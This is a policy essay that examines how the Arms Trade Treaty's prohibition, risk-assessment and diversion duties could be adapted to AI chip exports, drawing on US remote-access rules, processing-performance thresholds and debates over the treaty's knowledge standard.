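# Writing Arms Trade Treaty export and diversion duties for AI chips

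## The treaty's sequence of tests and why AI chips strain it

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) sets common rules for the international trade in conventional arms. It covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks and warships down to small arms, along with their ammunition and some of their parts. A state that joins must run an export control system, refuse certain transfers, assess the risk of other exports before it licenses them, and take steps to keep the weapons from reaching anyone it has not approved. The exporting government decides whether to grant a licence, and it does not need approval from any international body.

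AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems, are not among the treaty's eight categories. But governments already restrict chip exports because they worry about what a buyer might do, which is roughly the concern behind the treaty. Drafters of a chip agreement could borrow the treaty's duties. Whether those duties would work for chips depends on the order in which a licensing officer applies them and on what the officer can know at each step.

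### Origin and membership

Article 1 of the *Arms Trade Treaty* (Canada Treaty Series, 2019) gives the treaty's purposes as peace and stability, less human suffering, and transparent and responsible conduct among states that trade in arms. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April 2013. The ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* page puts the vote at 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions, or 156 to 3 counting two delegations that later said they had meant to vote in favour. The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014, after fifty states had ratified it.

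In the latest official count, *Arms Trade Treaty Status of Participation*, Solmirano (2026), the head of the treaty's secretariat, listed 118 parties on 26 August 2026. Another 25 states had signed without ratifying, and 52 had done neither. Growth has slowed, with only seven new parties in five years according to *Universalisation* (2026) from Wilton Park, a British policy forum. Thirty-three of the fifty largest arms exporters are parties, but by Solmirano's figures they supplied only 48.5% of what those fifty exported in 2021–2025. Signatories supplied 43%, and the secretariat still counts the United States among them.

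For AI chips, the United States' absence from the treaty matters more than any other country's, because US companies design most of the leading processors and US officials run the strictest controls on them. Galbraith (2019) traces the history of that absence in *President Trump “Unsigns” Arms Trade Treaty After Requesting Its Return*. Secretary of State John Kerry signed the treaty in September 2013, President Obama sent it to the Senate in December 2016, and on 18 July 2019 the Trump administration notified the UN that the United States "does not intend to become a party". The notice mattered legally because international law obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. American practice was apparently never the obstacle, since Obama had told the Senate that the country needed no new laws or regulations to comply. One of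 the White House's stated objections in 2019 was that major exporters such as Russia and China had not joined.

China has since joined. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are also parties. Japan and the Netherlands sell machines that chip factories depend on, and South Korea makes much of the memory that sits beside the processor.

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced processors, yet Taiwan appears in none of the ATT Secretariat's lists, not even the list of states that have yet to join. Article 21 opens the treaty to "any State", and Article 27 makes the UN Secretary-General the depositary, who receives the documents by which states join. Since 1971 the UN has treated the government in Beijing as China's only representative, so the Secretary-General would be unlikely to accept an instrument of accession from Taipei. China is a member of the treaty, but its membership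 does not cover Taiwan's exports in practice because Beijing does not license them.

Membership is also patchy among the countries that receive chips. In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses AI chip exports, named five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of chips being diverted to an unauthorised user or use. Of the five, only Brazil is a party to the ATT. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have signed but not ratified it, and Indonesia has not signed.

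### From prohibition to licence

Article 6 comes first and sets flat prohibitions. A state may not authorise a transfer that would violate a binding measure of the UN Security Council, such as an arms embargo, or its obligations under other agreements it has joined. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows, at the time of authorisation, that the recipient or anyone else would use the weapons in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If any of these conditions holds, the commercial or strategic value of the sale is irrelevant. "Transfer" includes import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering as well as export, so the prohibitions also bind a state whose port the cargo merely passes through.

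If Article 6 does not block the deal, Article 7 applies, but only to exports. The exporting state must assess whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It must also assess whether someone could use the weapons to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, or an offence under the terrorism and organised crime treaties it has joined. It must take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children. Next it considers mitigating measures, which are conditions or joint programmes with the importing state that might reduce the risk. If it then finds an "overriding risk" of one of the listed harms, it must refuse the export.

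The treaty does not define "overriding", and the parties have deliberately not agreed on a definition. The draft *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), from the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, lists "overriding risk" and "knowledge at the time of authorization" among six key concepts. It describes how various states approach these concepts and says it is not meant to establish a single interpretation.

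Article 11, which deals with diversion, is worded less strictly. Every state involved in a transfer must take measures to prevent diversion. The exporter must assess the risk and consider mitigation, and may then examine the parties to the deal, ask for more documents or assurances, or decline to authorise the export. Refusal is compulsory only once the Article 7 threshold is met, so a serious diversion risk forces a refusal only if it also amounts to an overriding risk of one of the harms in that article, for example because the likely recipient is a terrorist group. Article 11 also covers only the weapons themselves, not the ammunition and parts that Articles 6 and 7 include.

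The numbering of the articles doesn't quite match the order of the work, since the officer has to consider diversion before issuing the licence. In an invented case, a manufacturer applies to export sixty armoured combat vehicles to the interior ministry of a country where police have shot demonstrators in one province. The officer starts with Article 6 and finds no embargo and no conflict with another treaty. The evidence of past abuse doesn't amount to knowledge that the ministry would use these vehicles in crimes against humanity or war crimes, so the officer moves on to Article 7 and considers whether the ministry could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of human rights law. It plainly could, so the officer looks for ways to lower the risk, such as an agreement that the ministry will keep the vehicles at border posts far from the province and let embassy staff visit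 them.

If the risk still looks overriding, the officer refuses the application. Otherwise, the officer considers the risk of diversion. The freight agent is a company registered last month, and a militia across the border is short of vehicles. The officer insists on a different agent and asks for an end-use certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. The officer then issues a detailed licence before the shipment, as Article 7 requires.

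A year later a newspaper prints photographs of the vehicles in the troubled province. Most of the exporting state's binding duties applied before the vehicles were shipped. Article 7(7) encourages, but does not require, the state to reassess the authorisation when it learns something new. Article 11(4) requires a state that detects a diversion to take "appropriate measures". It is debatable whether this is a diversion, because the ministry still has the vehicles and the treaty does not define the term.

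### AI chips and rented computing

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model means running huge amounts of text, images or other data through these chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Running the finished model also requires chips. A single chip is of little use for the largest models, so operators connect thousands of them in data centres to work on one task. They can also connect chips in separate buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest US controls, describes "linked" data centres that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

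The company that owns the chips is often not the one that uses them. In an arrangement called remote access, cloud providers rent out computing power over a network, by the hour or by the year, to customers who may be in another country and never take possession of the chips. One cluster can serve many customers at once, and the provider can move a customer's work from one group of chips to another without anyone outside the data center noticing.

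The most important export licence for advanced chips is the American one. BIS licenses shipments from the United States, and the United States also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a processor shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia may need a BIS licence. Morrison Foerster says these controls have been building up since October 2022 and aim to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models, both military and civilian.

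US chip export rules change quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau handles applications in January, and the November rule added a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The American chip controls therefore already use a list from arms control, but it is the US government's own list, while Article 6 refers to the Security Council's.

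### Where chips differ from arms

If the same officer received an application to export ten thousand AI chips to a cloud company with a clean record, the officer could apply the tests in the same order but would learn much less from them.

Most uses of these chips are harmless, such as recommending films, translating documents and answering customers' questions. The same hardware can also train a model for military planning or for finding security flaws, and the officer could not tell from inspecting the shipment which use the buyer had in mind. BIS's November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see next, on the ground that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption is a judgement about one class of use and does not measure how much computing goes to each purpose.

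The treaty recognises that arms have lawful uses, including self-defence and peacekeeping. But an armoured vehicle has few uses, and the record of the unit that will drive it is a fair guide to which of them to expect. The ATT's preamble adds that arms regulation should not hamper legitimate trade in equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. That proviso is marginal for weapons, but in a chip treaty it would cover most sales.

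Article 11 exists because weapons can change hands after delivery, but a rifle has to travel to its new owner and may leave a trail of drivers, warehouses and border posts. A cloud provider can take on a new customer in an afternoon without moving the chips, and an existing customer can switch from harmless work to something else without a new contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies the November rule on the grounds that restrictions on shipping chips to a country achieve less if companies there can use the same chips through a data centre in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule therefore covers some changes of use after the original export, even where the current holder took no part in the first sale. The ATT's knowledge test, by contrast, applies only at the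 time of authorisation, and a chip may go on working for years after that.

The remaining difference is that an armoured vehicle must be present to do harm, while a chip may contribute to harm early, by training a model that its holder can then copy, send abroad or publish for anyone to download. BIS tried to control model weights directly through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created an export classification for them, but it never enforced the rule and formally removed the classification in November 2026. Controlling chips still limits a model's use to some extent after training, because running the model takes computing power, and running it for millions of users takes a great deal. But an exporting state that recovered every diverted chip would not get back a model that had already been trained on those chips and copied elsewhere.

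## Which chips and which transactions the duties would cover

The ATT's duties apply only to listed objects. Article 2(1) names battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery systems, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Article 2(2) lists the activities that count as a "transfer". An agreement on AI chips would need its own version of both paragraphs. The second is harder to write, because a customer can use a chip for years without anyone transferring it in the treaty's sense.

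### The treaty's list of arms

Article 3 adds the ammunition that the listed weapons fire, launch or deliver. Article 4 adds parts and components, but only if the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon.

The treaty names eight categories of arms without defining them, so Article 5 requires each party to keep a national control list and send it to the secretariat. For the seven categories of heavy weapons, a party's definitions must be at least as broad as those in the UN Register of Conventional Arms when the treaty entered into force in December 2014. Governments report their arms trade to the Register voluntarily. For small arms, the minimum comes from other UN instruments as they stood on the same date. These minimums have not changed since, regardless of what armies have bought. States may go further, and Article 5 encourages them to apply the treaty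 to "the broadest range of conventional arms".

The ATT doesn't cover general-purpose processors. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, is neither a weapon nor ammunition, and Article 5 encourages states to apply the treaty more broadly only to conventional arms. Governments that control such chips do so through separate lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The ATT doesn't require an Article 7 assessment merely because an item is on one of those lists.

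The treaty can cover a chip as part of a weapon. If a manufacturer solders a processor into a missile's guidance unit and ships the unit with the rest of the missile in pieces, Article 4 applies to the whole consignment. It almost certainly doesn't apply to a crate of the same processors sold to an electronics distributor, even if the distributor supplies a missile factory, because nobody can assemble a missile from processors alone. A single mission computer sent as a spare for a fighter aircraft is harder to classify. On a literal reading, one spare doesn't provide the capability to assemble an aircraft, but a state may choose to control every part designed for a weapon. Even when Article 4 covers a chip, the diversion duties in Article 11 don't apply to it. Data centre chips used to train a targeting model are not parts of the weapon, because only the software goes into it.

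The parties have shown little interest in changing this. The *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) from the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation describes a March meeting where the most pressing problem with control lists was that many parties still lack a comprehensive one. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo explained how they were compiling theirs. Some delegations raised dual-use technology, the blurring of civilian and military uses, and artificial intelligence. Others replied that small arms and weapon parts mattered more to many states. The chair acknowledged the delegations that had raised these technologies and then recalled that "the ATT applies to conventional arms".

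The meeting heard about armed drone boats, which should be easier to cover than chips. A British member of the expert group that reviews the UN Register reported that the Register's warship category currently excludes smaller uncrewed vessels with advanced capabilities, and that the review had produced no concrete outcome. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation also put off deciding whether to create an informal technical group on scope and control lists. States are unlikely to agree to list AI chips if they can't readily agree to list armed boats. Formally amending the treaty would be slow, since Article 20 lets the parties consider amendments only every three years, and an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

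A separate chip agreement could still follow Article 5 in setting an international minimum that national lists build on, but it could not fix that minimum as of the day the agreement entered into force.

### Drawing a line around the chips

Data-centre accelerators and gaming graphics cards are technically similar, so drafters would have to separate them by numerical thresholds. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed introduced by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). To calculate it, the exporter takes the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and doubles it, because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The exporter then multiplies the result by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. If the chip supports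 several number formats, the exporter uses the highest result, excluding any gains from skipping zeros in the data.

Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without that shortcut. Multiplying by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast but the bit length doubles.

A threshold per chip is the simplest definition for a customs officer to apply, because the officer can look up the model number. The main American threshold is 4,800 TPP (total processing performance), just below the rating of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020. It became outdated quickly. By 2023 a video game card, the RTX 4090, exceeded it, and Nvidia brought out a slower version for China. The United States had earlier had the same problem with its threshold for whole computers. In 1996 it required clearance for sales to military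 buyers in countries such as China at 2,000 million theoretical operations a second, and by 2002 it had raised the level to 190,000 million.

Chip designers can also aim just below a threshold. The first American rule, in October 2022, combined processing speed with the speed of the connections between chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance per square millimetre, to stop sellers from offering several small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP was about 2,370, but it could read its memory faster than the much more powerful H100, and memory speed often decides how well a chip runs a finished model. TPP does not measure memory, so the H100 and H200 have the same rating although the H200 has far more of it. The US government imposed a separate licence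 requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 keeps the test for individual chips and adds one for the data centre. According to Morrison Foerster, a licence is required when covered chips will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered in China or the other restricted places. The table divides that threshold by each chip's TPP, calculated from Nvidia's published speeds. The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and the Rubin figure uses Nvidia's announced training speed.

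| Nvidia chip | Peak speed (trillions of operations a second) | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 | 301 |
| B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 |
| Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | 86 |

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold has fallen from a room of servers to little more than one rack. Some of this drop is an artefact of the formula. The B300 performs 8-bit arithmetic no faster than the B200, but its 4-bit speed, and therefore its TPP, is 50% higher. A customer who trains in 8-bit numbers therefore reaches the limit with a third fewer B300s than B200s, and gets less computing power.

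A limit on total TPP still stays useful longer than a limit per chip, because designers can't avoid it by splitting one fast processor into several slow ones, provided that each remains a covered chip. However, developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a fixed limit will permit more capable models every year. Meanwhile, falling prices will bring ordinary businesses above it. The first trend is a reason to lower the limit and the second is a reason to raise it, so an agreement would need someone with the authority to decide between them.

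TPP also measures speed, so a customer below the limit can do more total computation by running the chips longer. Twelve million TPP is 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the software keeps the chips at 40% of their peak, a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job, a year's work comes to about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just short of the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A treaty could add a second limit on total operations over a year, though only the cloud provider would have the records to apply it.

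The more obvious way around a site limit is to use several sites, so the November rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres, meaning networked facilities that work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether they should separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation hampers training, because the chips must exchange results constantly. It makes little difference to running a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users. A customer could also rent below the threshold from four unrelated providers, and none of them would know about the others. A treaty would have to specify whether to total computing by customer, provider or building, and a total per customer would work only if providers reported to a common register.

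The remaining option is to leave the numbers out of the treaty and have a technical body revise a list. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group of 42 states, maintains lists of arms and dual-use goods this way, but it decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block changes. Since 2022 several governments have added new semiconductor controls to their national lists without waiting for the group to agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better procedure. It lists controlled chemicals in an annex, and a change recommended by its executive council takes effect unless a member objects, in which case the full membership decides. Even with this procedure, updates can take longer than Nvidia takes to release new chips. The Novichok nerve agents were added to the annex only in June 2020, more than two years after the poisoning in Salisbury, England, that made them notorious.

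The best design is probably a treaty that defines covered chips by reference to an annex, which would set a limit per chip and a limit per customer. A technical body could change both limits by a qualified majority within months. This design would be politically vulnerable, because states with chip companies would lobby the body and a determined minority could stall it. A default rule would help. For example, the body could be required to review every limit each year, and any proposed change would take effect unless a set share of members voted against it.

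### When renting counts as a transfer

The ATT does not define export, import or any of the other activities it counts as a "transfer". When Switzerland and Liechtenstein ratified, they declared that these terms include gifts, loans and leases. Under that interpretation, a transfer requires neither payment nor a change of ownership, but a leased tank still has to be physically delivered to the army that leases it. Someone who rents an AI chip over a network receives only the results of the computation, so on any natural reading of Article 2(2), no transfer has taken place.

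American law had the same gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces it to a January 2009 advisory opinion. In that opinion, the bureau concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. Data centres could therefore offer remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips required a licence. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

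The November rule closes much of the gap by regulating the chips according to what the data centre will do with them. It does not declare computing power itself an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide computing above the threshold to or for a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

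The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H200s to serve European hospitals, and two years later it rents 800 of them to the Dutch subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The operator must get an American licence, even though the chips stay in their racks and Nvidia has no part in the deal, because 800 H200s come to about 12.7 million TPP and the customer's parent is Chinese. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content does not apply, so mixing the chips with foreign equipment would not remove the licence requirement.

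Unlike the ATT, US regulations have a term for this kind of change. A "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. A chip treaty could borrow that idea and explicitly add renting. For example, it could extend "transfer" to any change in the end use or end user of covered chips, and to providing computing capacity on them, above the limit in the annex, to a person located in or controlled from another state.

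Such a clause has to say which state is responsible. Under Article 7 of the ATT, the exporting state assesses the risk, and there is normally only one exporting state. A rental can involve the state that exported the chips, the state where the data centre stands, and the state where the provider has its headquarters. The United States avoids the choice by claiming authority over the chips wherever they are, and it tells existing operators that they must get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Few other governments could make that threat work. A treaty would do better to put the first duty on the state that hosts the data centre, because that state can inspect the building and demand records. The host state would also have to notify the state that supplied the chips.

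Resellers are a further complication, because a company may rent a block of computing and sell it on in smaller pieces, much as an arms broker arranges deals in weapons it never holds. A researcher from Conflict Armament Research, an investigative organisation, told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation that national definitions of brokering are often narrow. Some states regulate only brokers on their own territory, while others also cover their citizens abroad, which leaves gaps in some places and overlapping authority in others. Canada looks for the "directing mind" of a deal, and participants said that the term should include anyone with a substantive role in arranging it. That test would also work well for computing resellers, and it would exclude companies that only supply parts such as network cable.

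Drafters should be more careful with Article 2(3), which exempts arms that a state moves abroad for its own use and still owns. Giving companies the same exemption would free much of the chip trade from the duties, because the largest cloud providers ship processors to data centres they own in other countries. The November rule has a narrower exemption. Its new licence requirement for five countries singled out for diversion risk does not apply to shipments to companies with an American parent. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says that this exemption depends on monthly reports.

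The headquarters test is the part of the American model that a treaty could not adopt if it were meant to include China, because the test depends on an American list of embargoed countries and China is on it. The test is a sensible way to identify who is behind a subsidiary. The bureau also expects data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control, which makes the test harder to avoid by moving the head office, as the AI company Manus did from China to Singapore in 2025. A chip agreement meant to include China would have to treat control from abroad as a reason to examine a customer, and leave the decision to the assessment that follows.

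### Objections to the November rule

Lawyers object mainly to what the rule says about past conduct. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote customers "significant but contestable". The bureau answers that the control is "a logical extension" of existing ones, since exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. That is a persuasive argument for the new policy, but as an account of earlier law it is hard to reconcile with two opinions in which the bureau had said that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations. A treaty could avoid the dispute by including an explicit transition period, as the American rule does by giving providers of services already under way 90 days to obtain a licence.

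Critics also object to how the government made the rule. The Commerce Department issued it without prior notice and comment, citing its powers under a 2018 export control law (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. The speed is defensible because a long consultation would have given customers time to sign contracts and operators time to stock up. But it also gave companies that know how data centres share work no formal chance to test the definition of "linked" before it bound them. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method for adding sites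 together as key issues for industry to raise.

The commercial cost may be large. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a news digest's summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. That total includes deals that were only postponed, and it comes from the first weeks, when many customers would have paused to take legal advice whatever the rule said. The government's reply to the charge of overreach is its exemption for recommender systems and its case-by-case review, which at least gives harmless projects a route to approval.

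It is also uncertain how much the rule will slow Chinese developers. The same summary reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them on chips abroad, and running models is the work easiest to divide among unlinked sites. The laboratories have hardware to train on at home. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis's own article, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, roughly enough for a thousand H200 clusters of the threshold size. A strict rule on renting could push some customers from foreign data centres, where a provider can at least see who is paying, towards chips that no outside government can inspect. Defenders of the rule can answer that smuggled chips are scarce and expensive, and that unlimited renting would add to the chips Chinese developers can use.

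## Absolute prohibitions and the knowledge they require

If a deal falls within a treaty's scope, the exporting state must then determine whether it may license the deal at all. Article 6 of the ATT prohibits a licence if a Security Council measure or another treaty forbids the transfer, or if the state knows that someone would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

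If one of these conditions holds, the state must halt the export without weighing other factors, as the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation explains in its voluntary guide. Under Article 7, by contrast, the state weighs several factors and must consider mitigating measures. A sale that Article 6 forbids remains forbidden even if the buyer offers to accept inspectors.

The line is less clear in practice. Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* (2026), a tool that a coalition of campaign groups produced for licensing officers, has the officer consider mitigation before rating how likely the recipient is to use the weapons in a listed crime. The two positions are compatible if a mitigating measure may change the facts but may not outweigh them. For example, sending rifles to a customs service far from the fighting instead of the army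 makes a war crime less likely. But an officer who wants to approve a sale can present almost any promise as a change in the facts, so a chip treaty should let the officer count only measures already in place on the day of the decision.

### Security Council measures

Article 6(1) covers not only arms embargoes but every binding measure the Security Council adopts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, including sanctions on named people and companies if they concern the transfer of covered weapons. A resolution that only condemns a government does not trigger the prohibition, although Control Arms points out that it may be useful evidence at a later step. Embargoes generally forbid indirect supply too, so the officer has to consider whether the goods might reach the embargoed party through someone else.

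The treaty's ban on transfers that violate Security Council sanctions would carry over to chips almost unchanged, because the Council has already decided whom to sanction and the officer only has to look it up. At least one existing measure, Resolution 2397 of 2017, covers chips. It forbids states to supply North Korea with goods in chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code, which include computers and integrated circuits. But most UN embargoes cover only arms and related materiel, so a state could comply with the one on Libya and still sell AI chips there.

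Renting needs an extra sentence. The sanctions on Al-Qaida and Islamic State already cover economic resources of every kind, including those used for internet hosting, so a cloud contract with a listed member of either group is probably illegal now. The North Korean measure concerns goods, and a front company that rents chips in a third country receives none. A chip treaty could close that gap as follows:

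> A Party shall not authorise a transfer of covered chips that would violate its obligations under a binding Security Council measure. If such a measure forbids supplying covered chips to a person, the Party shall also not authorise renting computing capacity on covered chips to that person.

The prohibition would be easy to apply but would rarely matter. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council measure, so the Council will not name a laboratory that any of them wants to protect.

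### Obligations under other treaties

Article 6(2) forbids a transfer that would violate the state's obligations under agreements it has joined, "in particular" those on the transfer or trafficking of conventional arms. States told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation that agreements on cluster munitions, organised crime, corruption and human rights can all be relevant. The paragraph does not cover customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, but Control Arms suggests checking it at the same time to avoid doing the work twice.

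Article 6(2) bars transfers that would violate a state's obligations under other international agreements it has joined. Two parties to the ATT can therefore face different prohibitions, and a state can end one by leaving the agreement it comes from. Since Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, Article 6(2) no longer bars it from transferring cluster munitions on the basis of that convention.

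Existing treaties already contain some of what a chip treaty would need. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise not to help anyone, in any way, with an activity that the convention bans. A state that licensed chip exports to a company it knew was designing nerve agents would break that promise even without a chip treaty. A chip treaty would also require the licensing officer to check whether the company was doing such work.

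An agreement on AI could add more, depending on how states wrote it. Suppose a group of states bans systems able to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. If each state promises only not to build such a system itself, a member that sells chips to an outsider for that purpose breaks no promise, and Article 6(2) would not prohibit the sale on that basis. The general law on aiding another state's wrong would not prohibit it either, because the outsider never accepted the ban and so commits no wrong under it. If each state also promises not to help anyone else build one, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the member has to refuse the sale.

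The treaty-obligations paragraph would therefore work for chips if the AI agreement banned assistance as well as the activity itself, and if the chip treaty named that agreement in an annex binding every party. Without the annex, buyers could turn to whichever supplier had made the fewest commitments.

### What a state has to know

Article 6(3) applies if the state "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the weapons "would be used" in a listed crime. The parties disagree about what counts as knowledge. The narrowest standard is actual knowledge, where officials are certain or nearly certain of what will happen. Constructive knowledge also includes what they ought to have known. Wilful blindness, where officials suspect the truth and choose not to ask, falls between the two.

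Control Arms traces the argument for requiring actual knowledge to the law of state responsibility, specifically the rule on aiding another state's wrongful act. That rule's drafters rejected an "ought to have known" standard and required that the assisting state intend to further the wrongful act. The wording of Article 6(3) also gives this reading some support. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes commanders liable for crimes that they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about, and the ATT's negotiators could have used the same formula but did not.

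The reply is that Article 6(3) is meant to prevent crimes, whereas state responsibility assigns blame after they occur. The drafting history supports this. An earlier draft would have banned only transfers made for the purpose of facilitating the crimes, but negotiators dropped that wording after the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that requiring intent made the provision inoperable. Control Arms also argues from the verb that knowing a weapon "would" be used is a lower standard than knowing it "will" be used and a higher one than knowing it "could" be.

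In *Article 6.3* (2022), a presentation to the treaty's working group, the ICRC's Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit reads the treaty to mean that a state knows what it "can normally be expected to know" from information that it has or can reasonably get. The state must refuse the transfer if that information gives it substantial grounds to believe that the recipient would use the weapons in a listed crime. The ICRC relies on the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. The court held that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide without being certain that genocide is coming. A state can be responsible if it knew of a serious danger, or if a state in its position would ordinarily have known.

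No government works with exact percentages, but suppose an officer estimates a 60% chance that a brigade would use a shipment of mortars to shell a town, based on the brigade's conduct last year. If Article 6(3) requires actual knowledge, that estimate falls short, and the application goes on to Article 7. On the Red Cross reading, a 60% chance backed by evidence almost certainly amounts to substantial grounds, and the officer must refuse.

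Most governments that answered the working group's questionnaire took knowledge to mean reliable facts available when they authorise the transfer. They differed over how much effort a state must make to find those facts. Some included facts the state should normally have been aware of, which in their view obliges officials to search for them. Others referred to facts at the state's disposal, public information, or information it can reasonably obtain, and some added the recipient's past and present behaviour. When the group discussed the ICRC's presentation, several states argued that only a constructive knowledge standard fits the treaty's purpose, because certainty is rare. Other participants held that the treaty requires at least actual knowledge.

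The Red Cross reading better suits a treaty meant to prevent harm, and most of the states that replied use a similar one. But replying was voluntary, and under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, state practice settles a treaty's meaning only when it shows that the parties agree. The parties do not agree on this point, and the national courts that have heard challenges to arms licences have not settled it for all of them.

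The broad reading of Article 6 can also go too far. The Control Arms checklist has officers rate the likelihood of a listed crime as low, medium or high, and a medium rating "likely prohibits transfer". If a medium likelihood of war crimes is enough to prohibit a transfer under Article 6, Article 7's "overriding risk" test has little use for those crimes. A chip treaty that kept Article 6's knowledge test should state the standard explicitly, and "substantial grounds to believe" is the best wording available.

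### The American definition

US export regulations define "knowledge" to include being certain or nearly certain of a fact, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which publishes the definition, can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards facts they know or deliberately avoids learning others.

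The definition covers wilful blindness but not honest carelessness, because a person has to be aware of the high probability. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", which would have brought the definition closer to the Red Cross reading. The current text keeps the earlier wording.

The two standards differ most over the duty to investigate. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance lets exporters rely on what a customer tells them unless they come across a "red flag", an abnormal circumstance that suggests an improper user, use or destination. Examples include a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. An exporter who sees a red flag must inquire, and one who proceeds without resolving it risks a finding of knowledge. Companies must not "self-blind", for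 instance by telling sales staff not to discuss what a product is for. The ICRC, by contrast, expects a state to look for information even when nothing seems odd.

American officials have begun to use the whole definition of knowledge. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells software for designing chips, agreed to pay $140 million over exports to a Chinese military university that was under US restrictions and had bought under another name. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) explains that the bureau based its part of the settlement on what the company had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability, and not only on actual knowledge.

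Under the American definition, a company that has knowledge usually needs a licence to export, whereas Article 6(3) bars a government from authorising a transfer if it has the relevant knowledge. Control Arms argues that a government's knowledge includes everything reasonably available to the state as a whole, so a licensing office cannot claim to be unaware of a UN report that its own diplomats have debated. This reading helps with arms, because embassies and intelligence services watch armies. But a government has far less information of its own about a data centre's customers, because the cloud provider holds the contracts and usage records.

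### Why the knowledge test would rarely stop a chip sale

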